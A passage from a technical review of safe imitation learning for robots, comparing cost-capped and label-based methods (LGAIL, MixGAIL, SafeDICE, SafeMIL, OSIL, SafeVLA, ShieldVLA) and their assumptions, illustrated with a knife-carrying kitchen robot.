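The exact figures warrant some caution. Shao and colleagues also report a score that combines return and excess cost. For GAIL in the goal task with the car, they report −0.86, but their formula gives 0.19 from the numbers above. Each result is an average over only five training runs, and the group was comparing LGAIL with its own methods. The experiments are also a mild test of learning from an unsafe expert, because none combines an expert who was dangerous most of the time with a cost cap near zero.

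### Taking turns instead of adding

The multiplier combines the imitation and cost objectives, so each policy update is a compromise between them. Shao and colleagues tried alternating between the objectives instead, without a multiplier. When the policy's average cost in a round is within the limit, the update only improves imitation; otherwise, it only reduces cost. In Safety Gym, this method stayed within the expert's average cost in four tasks and exceeded it by less than 2 in the others, but it got only 6% of the expert's return in Doggo's button task.

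Another method from Shao and colleagues keeps the multiplier but tunes it on separate data. Each round, it uses 70% of the data to update the policy and the other 30% to correct the multiplier, so that the weighted cost is similar in size to the imitation reward. They found that this method gave the best balance overall. It stayed within the expert's cost in four of the six Safety Gym tasks, but exceeded it by 13 in the button task with the car.

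*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) compares plain cloning with three attempts to make it safer on a racing task. Plain cloning broke the safety rules in 15.3% of episodes. Cloning only the demonstrations that passed a safety filter reduced this to 6.7% but made laps slower. Adding a safety loss with a fixed weight of 10 increased violations to 20.7%. The best method alternated imitation updates with a growing number of separate safety updates. It broke the rules in 1.0% of episodes and was as fast as plain cloning.

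Combined training with an adjustable weight, similar to a multiplier, was also slower and less safe than the alternating method, with violations in at least 5.7% of episodes. This suggests that finding the right weight isn't the only difficulty. It doesn't show that adding the objectives always fails, since combined training worked better with a fixed weight of 0.1 than with 10. Under the alternating method, violations fell from 11.7% of episodes with one safety update per round to 2.5% with seven.

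### What the guarantee assumes

Cheng and colleagues claim that their theoretical analysis shows LGAIL can learn a safe policy for any limit the designer sets. In *Towards Viable Imitation Learning*, a doctoral thesis from the same year, Cheng calls this a theoretical guarantee. A short argument from the update rule shows how a policy learned from dangerous recordings could have such a guarantee.

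Let $c_k$ be the measured cost in round $k$. Each round changes the multiplier by at least $\eta(c_k - d)$, because the only correction, at zero, is upwards. If the multiplier starts at zero and stands at $\lambda_N$ after $N$ rounds, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} (c_k - d) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_N}{\eta N}.$$

The left side of the inequality is the average amount by which the policies exceeded the cap. If the multiplier stays below some fixed value, the right side shrinks towards zero as training continues. In the kitchen, with a step size of 1 and the 30% expert, the multiplier never goes above 3.75, so the average danger over 1,000 rounds is at most about 1.4%. The expert's behaviour doesn't appear in the inequality and only affects how high the multiplier has to go.

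The inequality limits only the measured cost, so the designer has to know the cost function and the simulator has to compute it correctly. If the measurement misses a random half of the dangerous trips, a measured rate of 1% means a true rate of 2%. The error is much larger if the same half always goes unnoticed. This could happen, for example, if the cost only covers people in front of the robot, but the person in the recordings also pointed the knife at people behind. The cap then applies to only half of the original 30%. Under KL(agent, expert), the unpenalised actions keep their relative frequencies, so the unnoticed 15% grows to 17.5%. The robot is dangerous on 18.5% of trips, while the measured rate is 1%.

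The cap also has to be one that some policy can meet. Otherwise the multiplier rises indefinitely and the penalty eventually outweighs the imitation reward. This is unlikely in the kitchen, where the robot can always meet the cap by leaving the knife on the counter. But training may instead find a safe policy that doesn't do the task, as partly happened with Doggo.

How much skill the learner keeps depends on whether safe and skilful behaviour overlap, and often they don't. *DexDICE*, which sets the cap at zero, uses recordings from five tasks with the Point robot, and the share of high-performing runs that were also safe ranges from 3% to 47%. *DexDICE* therefore adds a second set of demonstrations in which every run is safe but only 10% perform well. These give the learner examples of safe behaviour that a single unsafe expert can't provide, but the method requires someone who can record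 them.

Another assumption is that training converges. *AutoCost* (2023) notes that multiplier methods make a policy safe only in the limit, with no guarantee for any single round of training. The inequality has the same weakness because it applies to the average over all rounds. If the multiplier oscillates, training can alternate between dangerous and overcautious policies. A designer who stops at round 1,000 gets that round's policy, which needs a separate test before it goes into a robot.

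Even that test is hard with a strict cap. If the true rate is exactly 1%, a hundred trips will include no dangerous ones about 37% of the time and two or more about 26% of the time. Shao and colleagues updated the multiplier after every 2,000 steps of practice, only two full runs at Safety Gym's standard length of 1,000 steps. This noise matters less for their tasks, which have dozens of unsafe steps per run, than it would for a rare and serious accident.

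Finally, the cap limits only the average cost. A robot that points the knife at someone on 1% of trips meets a 1% cap even if all those trips are in one home with a small child, where it does so every time. A cap of zero would rule this out, as *AutoCost* points out, but the measured cost could then never be below the cap, so the multiplier could never fall. Any accident or measurement error in training would raise the penalty permanently.

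Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, look beyond the average in a different way, by requiring the agent to do at least as well as the expert on a *risk profile*, which takes account of how bad the outcomes can get. This would catch a policy that is harmless on most days and disastrous on a few, but only if the expert is better than that, and a dangerous expert sets too low a standard.

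### Reading the limit from the expert

Several other methods also take their safety standard from the expert. This is reasonable when the expert knows a limit that the designer doesn't. Shao and colleagues give the example of an electric vehicle with sensors for battery level and temperature, where nobody has told the designer which values are safe. An experienced driver stays within the safe range, so the group's own methods use the expert's average cost as the cap:

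$$J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_E).$$

In the kitchen example, this sets the cap at 30% for the first person and 90% for the second. A robot that imitates either person perfectly has a measured cost equal to the cap, so the multiplier never rises and the robot carries the knife just as the person did.

The constraint can still reduce the additional danger from an imitator's own errors. GAIL exceeded the expert's cost in every Safety Gym task. Shao and colleagues' basic multiplier method, which used the expert's cost as its cap, reduced the excess in five of the six tasks. In the goal task with the car, for example, the excess fell from 20.6 to 1.5. But the cap still allows the 45 unsafe steps per run that the expert demonstrated.

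*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) describes a method that uses no cost signal. It matches the expert's occupancy measure while keeping the policy's choices as varied as possible, and it assumes that the demonstrations respect the constraints. By the total-variation bound on cost, this can work only if the expert is careful.

Inverse constraint learning is a method for inferring what the expert regards as forbidden. In the usual version, the designer knows the task reward, and the algorithm looks for behaviour that would have earned more of it but that the expert avoided. Suppose that carrying the knife blade-first saves a second because the robot doesn't have to turn it round. If a careful person always takes the extra second, the algorithm can infer that the faster way is forbidden, but if a careless person takes the faster way, it infers that this is allowed.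 Demonstrations of many different tasks make the algorithm less likely to forbid something harmless that the person merely had no reason to do, though they don't help with a bad habit that the person has in every task.

The lowest-cost demonstration can be a better basis for the cap than the average. The person who carries the knife blade-first on 30% of trips has many trips with zero cost, and a cap based on those would be zero. But if someone always carries it blade-first, every trip has a cost of 1, and the 90% rule that Shao and colleagues used for LGAIL would allow the robot to be dangerous on nine trips out of ten. The designer then has to base the cap on something other than the demonstrations.

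## Learning the safety term from examples of bad behaviour

A cost cap needs a cost function, but some dangers are hard to express as a formula. Many people could watch a recording of a frightening driver and object to it, though few could write a formula for what makes the driving frightening. Several methods replace the written cost function with these judgements. They learn from *non-preferred trajectories*, which are recorded runs that someone has labelled as examples of what the robot should avoid. Such runs often exist already, for instance in the data recorders of crashed cars.

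The label is hard to learn from because it covers the whole run. A drive that ends in a crash may consist of ten minutes of ordinary driving and two seconds of bad driving, and the label doesn't separate them.

### MixGAIL: keeping away from bad examples

Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *MixGAIL*, gave GAIL a second set of recordings, this time of driving to avoid. The policy still earns GAIL's imitation reward, but it also earns a *constraint reward*, which compares the car's current situation $s$ with the situations in both sets:

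$$\mathrm{CoR}(s) = \frac{k(d_E)}{k(d_E) + k(d_N)}, \qquad k(d) = \left(1 + \frac{d}{h}\right)^{-\frac{h+1}{2}}.$$

Here $d_E$ is the root-mean-square distance from $s$ to all the expert's situations, and $d_N$ is the same distance to all the situations in the bad runs. The function $k$ shrinks with distance, and $h$ sets how sharply. The constraint reward is 0.5 when the car is equally far from both sets and rises towards 1 as the car gets relatively closer to the expert's set. With $h = 1$, a car at distance 1 from the expert's set and 3 from the bad one gets a reward of 0.67. The weight on this reward shrinks during training because the discriminator becomes more reliable.

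The constraint reward is not used to train the discriminator. This avoids a problem with a more obvious design, which would show the bad runs to the discriminator and train the policy to look unlike them. The same action in the same situation often appears in both good and bad runs. For example, steering gently along a straight is part of good laps and also of laps that end in a wall. The good examples would then push the discriminator one way on that action and the bad examples the other way, making training unstable.

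Lee and colleagues tested both designs in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. GAIL received about 49,000 steps of expert driving. MixGAIL received half as many, plus about 24,000 steps from a partly trained policy that kept hitting or scraping the edge of the track. GAIL needed 3.66 million steps of practice to reach 95% of the expert's score, and MixGAIL needed 2.65 million. The version that showed bad runs to the discriminator needed 2.78 million, so the conflict slowed learning only slightly here. However, that version's final score was lower, and it trained badly when the initial weight on the bad examples was too high.

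The result was clearer with the radio-controlled car. The car had 20 laser distance readings and controlled only its steering, and a trial ended when it hit a wall or finished the circuit. People drove the expert runs, while the bad runs came from a half-trained GAIL policy that crashed. The score measured how far the car got. Over four trials, MixGAIL finished at 97% of the expert's score and GAIL at 80%.

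In both tests the bad driver was also incompetent, so avoiding the bad examples and driving well were the same goal. Neither test included a skilled driver with a dangerous habit, and the formula suggests that MixGAIL would struggle with one. The squared root-mean-square distance from a point to a set of points equals the squared distance to the set's average plus a constant for its spread. The constraint reward therefore depends only on each set's average situation and spread. If the good and bad knife runs differ in three steps out of a hundred, their averages are almost the same, and the constraint reward is close to 0.5 everywhere, including where the blade points at someone.

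### Safe CoR on the Jackal robot

In a later method from the same laboratory, Kwon, Lee and colleagues, in *Safe CoR*, used the constraint reward to compare two experts. One expert was trained to collect reward with little or no regard for safety, and the other put safety first. The constraint reward is high when the robot is in situations typical of the first expert and low when it is in situations typical of the cautious one. With $J$ as the total reward and $C$ as the total cost, the policy solves

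$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) + 0.1\,\mathrm{CoR}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi) + 0.01\,\mathrm{CoR}(\pi) \le \frac{d}{1-\gamma}.$$

The agent earns a bonus for resembling the reward-seeking expert, but doing so also uses up some of its safety allowance. Safe CoR uses demonstrations to guide training towards a better compromise between reward and cost. The designer still has to know both, so the method doesn't replace a written cost.

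Kwon and colleagues trained policies in a simulator and then ran them on a real Jackal, a wheeled robot that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. They added Safe CoR to three existing algorithms for reinforcement learning under a cost cap, which was set at 25 per run of 1,000 steps.

| Algorithm | Reward, without and with Safe CoR | Cost, without and with | Violations, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
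| SDAC | 9.4, 13.0 | 112.5, 58.1 | 348.7, 40.7 |
| CPO | 8.9, 16.3 | 36.2, 12.6 | 19.3, 0 |
| OffTRC | 21.6, 22.0 | 16.5, 17.3 | 0, 0 |

The paper's main result is that Safe CoR improved performance by 39% and cut violations by 88% on the real robot. Those percentages match only the SDAC results, where the cost was still more than twice the cap. CPO improved more and got under the cap. OffTRC, the best of the three algorithms, gained almost nothing because it already had no violations. Each figure is an average over only three training runs.

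Some of the improvement may not come from the demonstrations. The cap allows an average cost of 0.025 per step. A robot equally close to both experts has a constraint reward of 0.5, which adds 0.005 to its cost at every step and leaves 0.02 for real danger. Safe CoR therefore tightens the cap by about a fifth even when the demonstrations give no guidance. The Jackal tests don't include a plain algorithm with a cap of 20, which would separate the two effects. Kwon and colleagues did run SDAC without Safe CoR at a more cautious setting in a simulated goal task. That run had a lower cost than Safe CoR (13.6 compared with 21.7) but also a lower reward (13.8 compared with 19.3).

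### SafeDICE: subtracting the bad runs

MixGAIL and Safe CoR both need practice, which is risky on a real robot. In *SafeDICE* (2023), Jang, Kim and colleagues tried to learn from recordings alone. They assumed access to many unlabelled runs, some safe and some unsafe, and a few runs labelled as bad. All of the runs do the task well.

Pushing the policy as far as possible from the bad runs doesn't work, as Jang and colleagues explain, because a KL divergence has no upper limit and training can blow up. They used subtraction instead. If a share $m$ of the unlabelled pile is bad, then the occupancy measure of the safe runs is

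$$\rho_{\text{safe}} = \frac{\rho_U - m\,\rho_N}{1-m},$$

where $\rho_U$ describes the unlabelled pile and $\rho_N$ the labelled bad runs. The policy then clones the unlabelled recordings, with each step weighted according to this estimate.

Nobody knows $m$, but the data put an upper limit on it. Suppose that pointing the blade at someone takes up 2% of the steps in the labelled runs and 0.8% in the unlabelled pile. At most 40% of the pile can then be bad, or it would contain more of these steps. SafeDICE sets $m$ to the smallest such ratio over all situation-action pairs. With $m = 0.4$, the subtraction removes the dangerous step entirely, since $0.8 - 0.4 \times 2 = 0$. Lifting the knife from the drawer, which takes up 5% of the steps in both sets, stays at $(5 - 0.4 \times 5)/0.6 = 5\%$. The estimate of $m$ is exact if some action occurs only in bad runs. If the safe runs contain a little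 of every bad action, the estimate is too high and the method subtracts too much.

The method did best on a simulated two-legged walker. With ten labelled runs and 2,000 unlabelled ones, it cut the average cost to 69, compared with 152 for plain cloning. The share of runs that broke the safety limit fell from 22% to zero, with no loss of return. In the button task from Safety Gym, with 50 labelled runs, the cost fell only from 98 to 71, although the safe runs in the data averaged 12. The return also fell, from 89% to 71%, partly because the safe runs scored poorly.

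SafeDICE did less well in later comparisons with a different collection of recordings, where its policies were often about as dangerous as those from plain cloning. In *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) suggest that this is because the method assumes every run is either clearly safe or clearly dangerous, while real recordings include everything in between. This can't be the whole explanation, because SafeDICE also did poorly in the group's earlier test, which left out the runs in between. That test had only 200 unlabelled runs, at most a tenth as many as Jang and colleagues used, which may also have mattered.

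### One label for a hundred steps

Newer methods learn a penalty for each step from labels on whole runs. Suppose that in a kitchen run of 100 steps, the blade points at somebody in three consecutive steps and the other 97 are fine. A viewer labels the run as bad without saying why.

Suppose the learner gives every step a penalty between 0 and 1 and adds these up to score the run. It would get a total of 3 by giving the three dangerous steps a penalty of 1 each and the rest 0, or by giving all 100 steps a penalty of 0.03. Giving a penalty of 1 to any other three steps would fit the label equally well, and there are 161,700 ways to choose three steps out of 100.

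The learner can narrow this down by comparing runs. Suppose 50 labelled runs each contain three blade steps, as do 30% of the unlabelled runs, and the rest contain none. The average is then 3 blade steps per labelled run and 0.9 per unlabelled run, so raising the penalty for a blade step raises the average score of the labelled runs more. Raising the penalty for lifting the knife from the drawer raises both averages equally, because every run includes that step, so it doesn't help explain the labels. The learner can infer that blade steps are associated with the label without anyone pointing them out.

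The learner can't infer that the blade-first steps are the reason for the label. Suppose the person carries the knife blade-first only when in a hurry and, in those runs, walks fast for ten steps beforehand. Labelled runs then average 10 fast steps and unlabelled runs average 3. That gap of 7 is larger than the 2.1 gap for blade-first steps, so fast walking explains the labels even better. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help. The learner would need runs in which the person hurries with the handle forward or walks slowly with the blade forward.

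The method also can't measure how bad each step is. With plenty of data and a separate penalty for every kind of step, the best fit gives the maximum penalty to steps that are more common in the labelled runs and zero to those that are less common. A step that brings the blade within a centimetre of someone's arm gets the same penalty as one that points it across the room, if both are more common in those runs. Because the score is a sum over steps, it also can't represent a danger that arises only from a combination of steps, such as holding the blade in a position that is harmless for one step but alarming for three.

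### SafeMIL: comparing bags of runs

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, base their method on *multiple instance learning*, in which labels apply to groups of items instead of single items. They draw a "bag" of $K$ runs from the labelled bad set and another from the unlabelled pile. A bag's score $S$ is the average total cost of its runs:

$$S(\text{bag}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{runs}}\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat c(s_t,a_t),$$

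where $\hat c$ is a neural network that outputs a cost between 0 and 1 for each step. Training minimises

$$-\ln\frac{e^{S_N}}{e^{S_N}+e^{S_U}},$$

which is small when the bad bag's score $S_N$ is well above the unlabelled bag's score $S_U$.

Bags help because the unlabelled pile also contains bad runs. If training compares one labelled run with one unlabelled run, the two may be equally bad, and training would still push their scores apart. If the share of safe runs in the pile is $q$, a bag of $K$ runs includes at least one safe run with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. Even when only 5% of the pile is safe, a bag of 128 includes a safe run 99.9% of the time.

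In practice the bags hold short segments of five or ten steps, which saves computation but makes the labels less reliable. A 100-step run has 96 five-step segments, and only seven include any of the three consecutive blade steps, so about 93% of the segments from a "bad" run show nothing dangerous. A bag of 128 segments from such a run would contain about nine dangerous ones, compared with about three in a bag from the unlabelled pile, and that difference is usually enough to rank the bags correctly. When Burnwal and colleagues varied the bag size, larger bags made the policy safer for a simulated swimmer, but in a goal-reaching task bags of 1 and 8 did slightly better than large ones.

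Once the network has learned the costs, the policy clones the unlabelled recordings with each run weighted by

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{predicted cost of the run}}{0.5}\right).$$

A run with a predicted cost of 3 gets about 1/400 of the weight of a run with a predicted cost of zero. This is a softer form of the clip grading that Tesla describes, except that a few dozen labels determine the weights of runs that nobody has watched. It also avoids much of the problem of blame, because the weight depends only on the total cost. Whether the cost is assigned to the blade steps or to the hurried walk before them doesn't matter, as long as the two occur together.

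The drawback is that the 97 harmless steps of a bad run lose their influence too. Burnwal and colleagues also tried weighting each step by one minus its predicted cost, which would preserve the influence of the harmless ones. The results were similar in the two tasks where they compared the two versions.

The tests of SafeMIL used six simulated tasks, with 50 labelled and 200 unlabelled runs each. In three tasks, a walker, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant" had to move as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit. In the other three, a small robot had to drive in circles, reach goals or press buttons while staying out of dangerous areas. The costs and returns below are relative to those of a reference policy trained with the true reward and cost, so a return of 100% equals that policy's return. The preference method assumes that unlabelled runs are better than labelled ones, learns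 a score from pairs of runs, and weights each step by that score.

| Task | Cost, cloning | Cost, SafeDICE | Cost, preference method | Cost, SafeMIL | Return, cloning | Return, SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 97% | 99% |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 | 87% | 87% |
| Ant | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 | 100% | 95% |
| Circle | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 | 108% | 94% |
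| Goal | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 | 170% | 146% |
| Button | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 | 102% | 95% |

SafeMIL is clearly better on the three speed tasks and loses almost no return. On the circle task, the simpler preference method has an eighth of SafeMIL's excess cost. On the button task, SafeMIL is no safer than plain cloning. The paper reports that SafeMIL's median performance is 3.7 times better than the best alternative, but this figure combines very different results. The ratio is about 30 for the ant, mainly because SafeMIL's excess cost there is close to zero.

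The averages also don't show how bad some runs were. In the worst fifth of the swimmer's runs, SafeMIL's excess cost was 56, more than five times its average.

Because SafeMIL only chooses among recorded runs, it needs some of them to be safe.

### OSIL: a learned cost with an adaptive penalty

OSIL, which the same group published in 2026, puts the learned cost back into a constrained problem. It starts with behaviour cloning under a limit on future cost, then turns the limit into a penalty, as Lagrange multiplier methods do.

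Training has three parts. A cost network learns from comparisons between labelled and unlabelled runs, in the same way as SafeMIL but without bags. A second loss makes the network represent steps from the same five-step segment in similar ways. A critic like BC-SAC's then estimates $Q_c(s,a)$, the future learned cost instead of the future reward. Finally, the policy minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \pi(a \mid s)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_c(s,\pi(s))\right],$$

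which is ordinary cloning plus a penalty on predicted danger.

The second loss affects the blame problem by spreading blame from bad steps to their neighbours. The network represents the steps just before the blade points at someone much like the bad steps themselves, so they tend to get similar costs. Some of these neighbouring steps are harmless, but the spread may also flag the turn of the wrist that brings the blade round, when the robot could still avoid the danger. Across the six tasks, removing this loss made the policies more dangerous on average, though not for the swimmer.

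Unlike SafeMIL, OSIL depends on which steps the cost network assigns a high cost to, because the penalty applies to individual actions. If the network assigns a high cost to the hurried walk, the policy learns to slow down and may keep pointing the blade.

The penalty weight adapts according to

$$\lambda = \frac{\bar\lambda}{\text{average of } \exp\left(Q_c(s,a) - Q_c(s,\pi(s))\right)},$$

where $a$ is the recorded action and $\bar\lambda$ is a number that the designer sets. If the policy's actions have a predicted cost 1 higher than the recorded ones, the weight rises to $2.7\bar\lambda$. If their predicted cost is 1 lower, it falls to $0.37\bar\lambda$.

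Unlike the multiplier in LGAIL, this weight depends on how the policy compares with the recordings, not on a cost limit. Burnwal and colleagues start from a constrained problem that includes such a limit, but it appears in neither of the formulas above. The weight can therefore settle while the policy is still far more dangerous than anyone wants. The designer controls safety only indirectly, through $\bar\lambda$, and no setting corresponds to a limit such as "at most 1% of trips". In tests on the circle task, the results were sensitive to $\bar\lambda$, although the adaptive weight gave safer policies than a fixed one.

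The experiments used the same six tasks, again with 50 labelled runs. The unlabelled set now contained every run with a good return, whatever its cost, which is closer to what a company might have in its archive. The paper reports that OSIL's policies were nearly 2.8 times safer overall than the best alternative, with competitive returns. Most results are in charts, and the comparison doesn't include SafeMIL, so it's unclear which of the group's two methods is better.

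Burnwal and colleagues also ran OSIL with the simulator's true cost in place of the learned one. This made almost no difference on the speed tasks but improved results on the circle task. On the goal and button tasks, both versions produced low-cost policies, but those trained with the learned cost earned less reward. One possible reason is that the learned cost made the robot avoid harmless things that happened to be common in the bad runs.

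### Wrong labels and missing dangers

Random labelling mistakes do limited damage. Suppose 20% of the runs labelled as bad were drawn at random from the unlabelled runs. The labelled runs then average 2.58 blade steps instead of 3, which is still 1.68 more than the unlabelled runs, down from 2.1. Tests of OSIL on the circle task are consistent with this. Its performance fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose from zero to 50%, but with 20% wrong labels it still did better than the alternatives.

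Consistent mistakes are worse. If viewers dislike jerky driving and label it as bad whether or not it's dangerous, the network will learn to treat jerkiness as the danger. Like Tesla's clip graders, viewers may also overlook habits they share with the drivers, and runs that show those habits will stay unlabelled.

A danger that nobody labels may even become more common. Suppose the person points the knife at someone in 30% of the unlabelled runs, carries a hot pan over a toddler's head in another 20%, and does nothing dangerous in the rest. The labelled examples are all knife runs. The pan steps are more common in the unlabelled runs than in the labelled ones, so the network learns that they are safe. When training discards the knife runs, pan runs go from 20% of all the unlabelled runs to 29% of the remaining runs.

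A small labelled set can easily miss a danger by chance. If a danger occurs in 2% of bad runs, a set of 50 labelled runs has about a 36% chance of containing no example of it, and a set of ten has about an 82% chance. OSIL did worse on the circle task as the number of labelled runs fell from 50 to 5, and the OSIL paper warns that an agent may not learn to avoid behaviour missing from the labelled set. Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on a related case, a small grid world with two forbidden routes that appeared in different proportions in the labelled and unlabelled runs. SafeDICE avoided both routes, but the labelled runs included examples of both.

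The choice of bad runs also matters. When the labelled runs were both dangerous and bad at the task, none of the methods that Burnwal and colleagues tried learned a safe policy on the circle or goal task. A run can fail in many ways, and 50 examples don't cover them. Crash recordings may therefore be less useful as bad examples than recordings of people who did the job well but dangerously, which someone would have to find by watching the recordings.

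### Scoring safety with a cost the simulator knows

These methods are meant for cases where nobody can write down the cost, but SafeDICE, SafeMIL and OSIL were all tested on tasks where the cost was already defined. The simulator adds cost for every step over the speed limit or inside a hazard. In the SafeMIL experiments, the labelled runs came from the highest-cost quarter, and the safe runs in the unlabelled data came from the lowest-cost quarter. OSIL's labelled runs came from the highest-cost 30%. The labels therefore follow the true cost much more closely than a person's impressions would, and the final score uses the same cost.

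This is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, because without a known cost nobody could tell which performed best, but it makes the problem easier. Whether a simulated ant is over the speed limit depends on one quantity, which the network can learn to compute from the ant's state. Whether a driver is frightening may depend on a pedestrian's age or which way a cyclist is looking, and the robot's sensors may not record either.

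Knowing the cost also helps researchers choose a method's settings. OSIL uses $\bar\lambda = 0.01$ for the speed tasks and 0.005 for the others, and SafeMIL uses segments of different lengths. In a simulator, a researcher can try several values and check the cost of each. Someone who has only recordings and labels would have to test each value on a real robot. For this reason, Jang and colleagues designed SafeDICE to have no such setting.

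The evidence that OSIL learns the right cost covers only the total for each run. Burnwal and colleagues compared predicted totals with true totals and found a good match in three tasks and a partial match in the other three. But if three steps in a hundred-step run each have a cost of 1, a network that assigns 0.03 to every step gets the right total while wrongly penalising the other 97. A user could check for this without writing a cost function by asking people to mark the dangerous moments in a few dozen runs, keeping those marks out of training, and seeing whether the network assigns its highest costs to the same moments.

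## Safety costs for robots trained on large demonstration sets

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the knife on the table", into robot movements. Most VLAs learn by imitating large collections of demonstrations. Nobody has watched every recording in these collections, so designers don't know which habits to penalize.

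A cost cap reduces collisions and similar accidents by VLAs, at least in simulation. It is much less clear how many of those accidents the VLAs copied from the demonstrations. The best evidence on that comes from small experiments in which researchers changed the demonstrations and retrained the robot.

### SafeVLA: a cost cap on a finished imitator

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, started with SPOC, a model that had learned by imitating millions of frames of simulated expert runs. SPOC moves through houses and picks things up with an arm. They defined five kinds of unsafe event:

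- Corners: the robot gets stuck or keeps colliding in a tight space.
- Blind spots: it hits something that it saw earlier but can't see now.
- Fragile collections: it damages or displaces fragile things near the object it is handling.
- Critical points: it makes a precariously placed object fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
- Dangerous equipment: it touches something like a lit stove or exposed wiring.

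Each violation has a cost of 1. When an event takes several steps to develop, the last step gets the whole cost, which makes credit assignment harder.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the model in a simulator, using a collection of 150,000 generated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 objects. The tasks were to find a named object, pick one up, or do both ("fetch"). Training rewarded task completion and used a Lagrange multiplier to penalise safety cost above a cap, which was set at 20% of FLaRe's cost. FLaRe is an earlier method that fine-tunes imitation-trained models for task success alone.

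Unlike LGAIL, this objective does not reward resemblance to the demonstrations, so no discriminator rewards the unsafe habit while the multiplier penalises it. The demonstrations only determine where training starts. If a robot can lay the table just as well with the knife handle-first, even a small penalty favours turning the knife round, provided the robot sometimes tries it. The drawback is having to write a reward for the task, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary.

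| Policy | Find: success, cost | Pick up: success, cost | Fetch: success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, imitation only | 43.0%, 13.5 | 86.0%, 10.3 | 14.0%, 14.0 |
| FLaRe, task reward only | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| FLaRe with cost subtracted from the reward | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Zhang and colleagues' main result is that SafeVLA reduced cost, the average number of violations per run, by 83.58% and raised success by 3.85% compared with FLaRe. SPOC is the better baseline for judging how a limit on violations affects a robot trained by imitation. Summed over the three tasks, SafeVLA's violations per run were 73% lower than SPOC's. In the fetch task alone the reduction was 42%, but SafeVLA also completed that task more than four times as often, and a robot that rarely gets as far as reaching for the object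 has fewer chances to knock things over.

The same task shows what happens without a safety term. FLaRe's training for success alone tripled the cost, from 14.0 to 43.4.

Most of the improvement came from fewer ordinary collisions. Corners and blind spots made up 94% of SPOC's cost, and SafeVLA cut the cost from corners from 7.5 to 0.5 and from blind spots from 5.1 to 1.1. Contact with dangerous equipment fell from 0.22 to 0.07 per run, but FLaRe reached 0.02 without any safety penalty. The cap applies to the total of all five categories, so touching a lit stove counts the same as bumping into a door, and a rare event barely affects the multiplier. Zhang and colleagues chose equal costs for simplicity and say that real deployment would need costs weighted by severity.

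In separate tests of the method's parts, no fixed penalty that met the cap achieved as high a success rate as the adjustable multiplier. A stricter cap made the robot safer but may have slightly reduced its success rate. PID control, which had damped the oscillations of a simulated walking robot, gave no consistent benefit here. It slightly lowered the safety cost of finding objects but raised the safety cost of picking them up from 0.4 to 2.3.

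### Safety signals other than counted collisions

SafeVLA's costs rely on a simulator that reports every collision. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) instead uses a separate vision-language model to rate each camera frame. For obstacle avoidance, the model answers five questions: how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading for it, whether the robot is touching it, how hidden it is, and how much room there is to manoeuvre. A weighted sum of the answers becomes a safety margin $\ell$, which is positive for safe frames and negative for unsafe ones. ShieldVLA calibrates the margin using one label per run that records whether anything unsafe happened.

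SafeMIL and OSIL had to infer from such labels which steps were dangerous. Here the questions already indicate which moments are likely to be dangerous, but they only cover dangers that somebody thought to ask about, and none of the five would detect which way a knife is pointing.

Tayal and Nambi also replace total cost with the worst moment ahead. Their critic estimates

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \ell(s_t),$$

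the smallest discounted margin that the robot will meet if it behaves as safely as possible from now on. Suppose the margin is −0.1 for ten steps in one run and −1 for a single step in another. Ignoring discounting, both runs have a total cost of 1, but their worst margins are −0.1 and −1.

If the critic predicts that the robot's action leaves a safe way to continue, ShieldVLA's update improves only the task reward. Otherwise, the update improves only safety. Shao and colleagues alternated in a similar way, but they switched between whole rounds of training, while ShieldVLA switches from one situation to the next.

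Tayal and Nambi report that, across five environments, their method had 57% less safety cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 13 percentage points higher. They object that SafeVLA limits cost only on average, which allows occasional serious violations. Their own method still has some of this problem, because the strength of its safety updates depends on average cost per run, and they acknowledge that the critic's estimates contain errors.

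Another option is to compare whole runs. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SafeVLA-Bench* with π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. They recorded 1,600 runs on simulated tabletop tasks and formed 607 pairs. The two runs in each pair began in the same state and completed the task, but only one was safe. Preference training then made the safe run more likely relative to the unsafe one. The share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

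Both runs in a pair succeed, so the model can't improve its score just by becoming more competent, as it could with MixGAIL's crash recordings. But the method requires a policy that is already safe some of the time, because a robot that always carried the knife blade-first, for example, would produce no pairs to learn from.

### Did the danger come from the demonstrations?

A fine-tuned model that collides less often may have unlearned a copied habit or become better at moving around. Zhang and colleagues' comparisons don't include the safety cost of the expert runs SPOC was trained on, so it's unclear from them how much of its dangerous behavior was copied. Blind-spot collisions, which account for more than a third of SPOC's safety cost, look like failures of memory.

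Poor perception doesn't fully explain the safety costs either. Zhang and colleagues also tested two versions of SPOC that received the true object detections. Both completed far more of the find and fetch tasks than the same models without those detections. Safety cost rose in all three tasks for the smaller model and fell in all three for the larger one, though hardly at all when finding objects.

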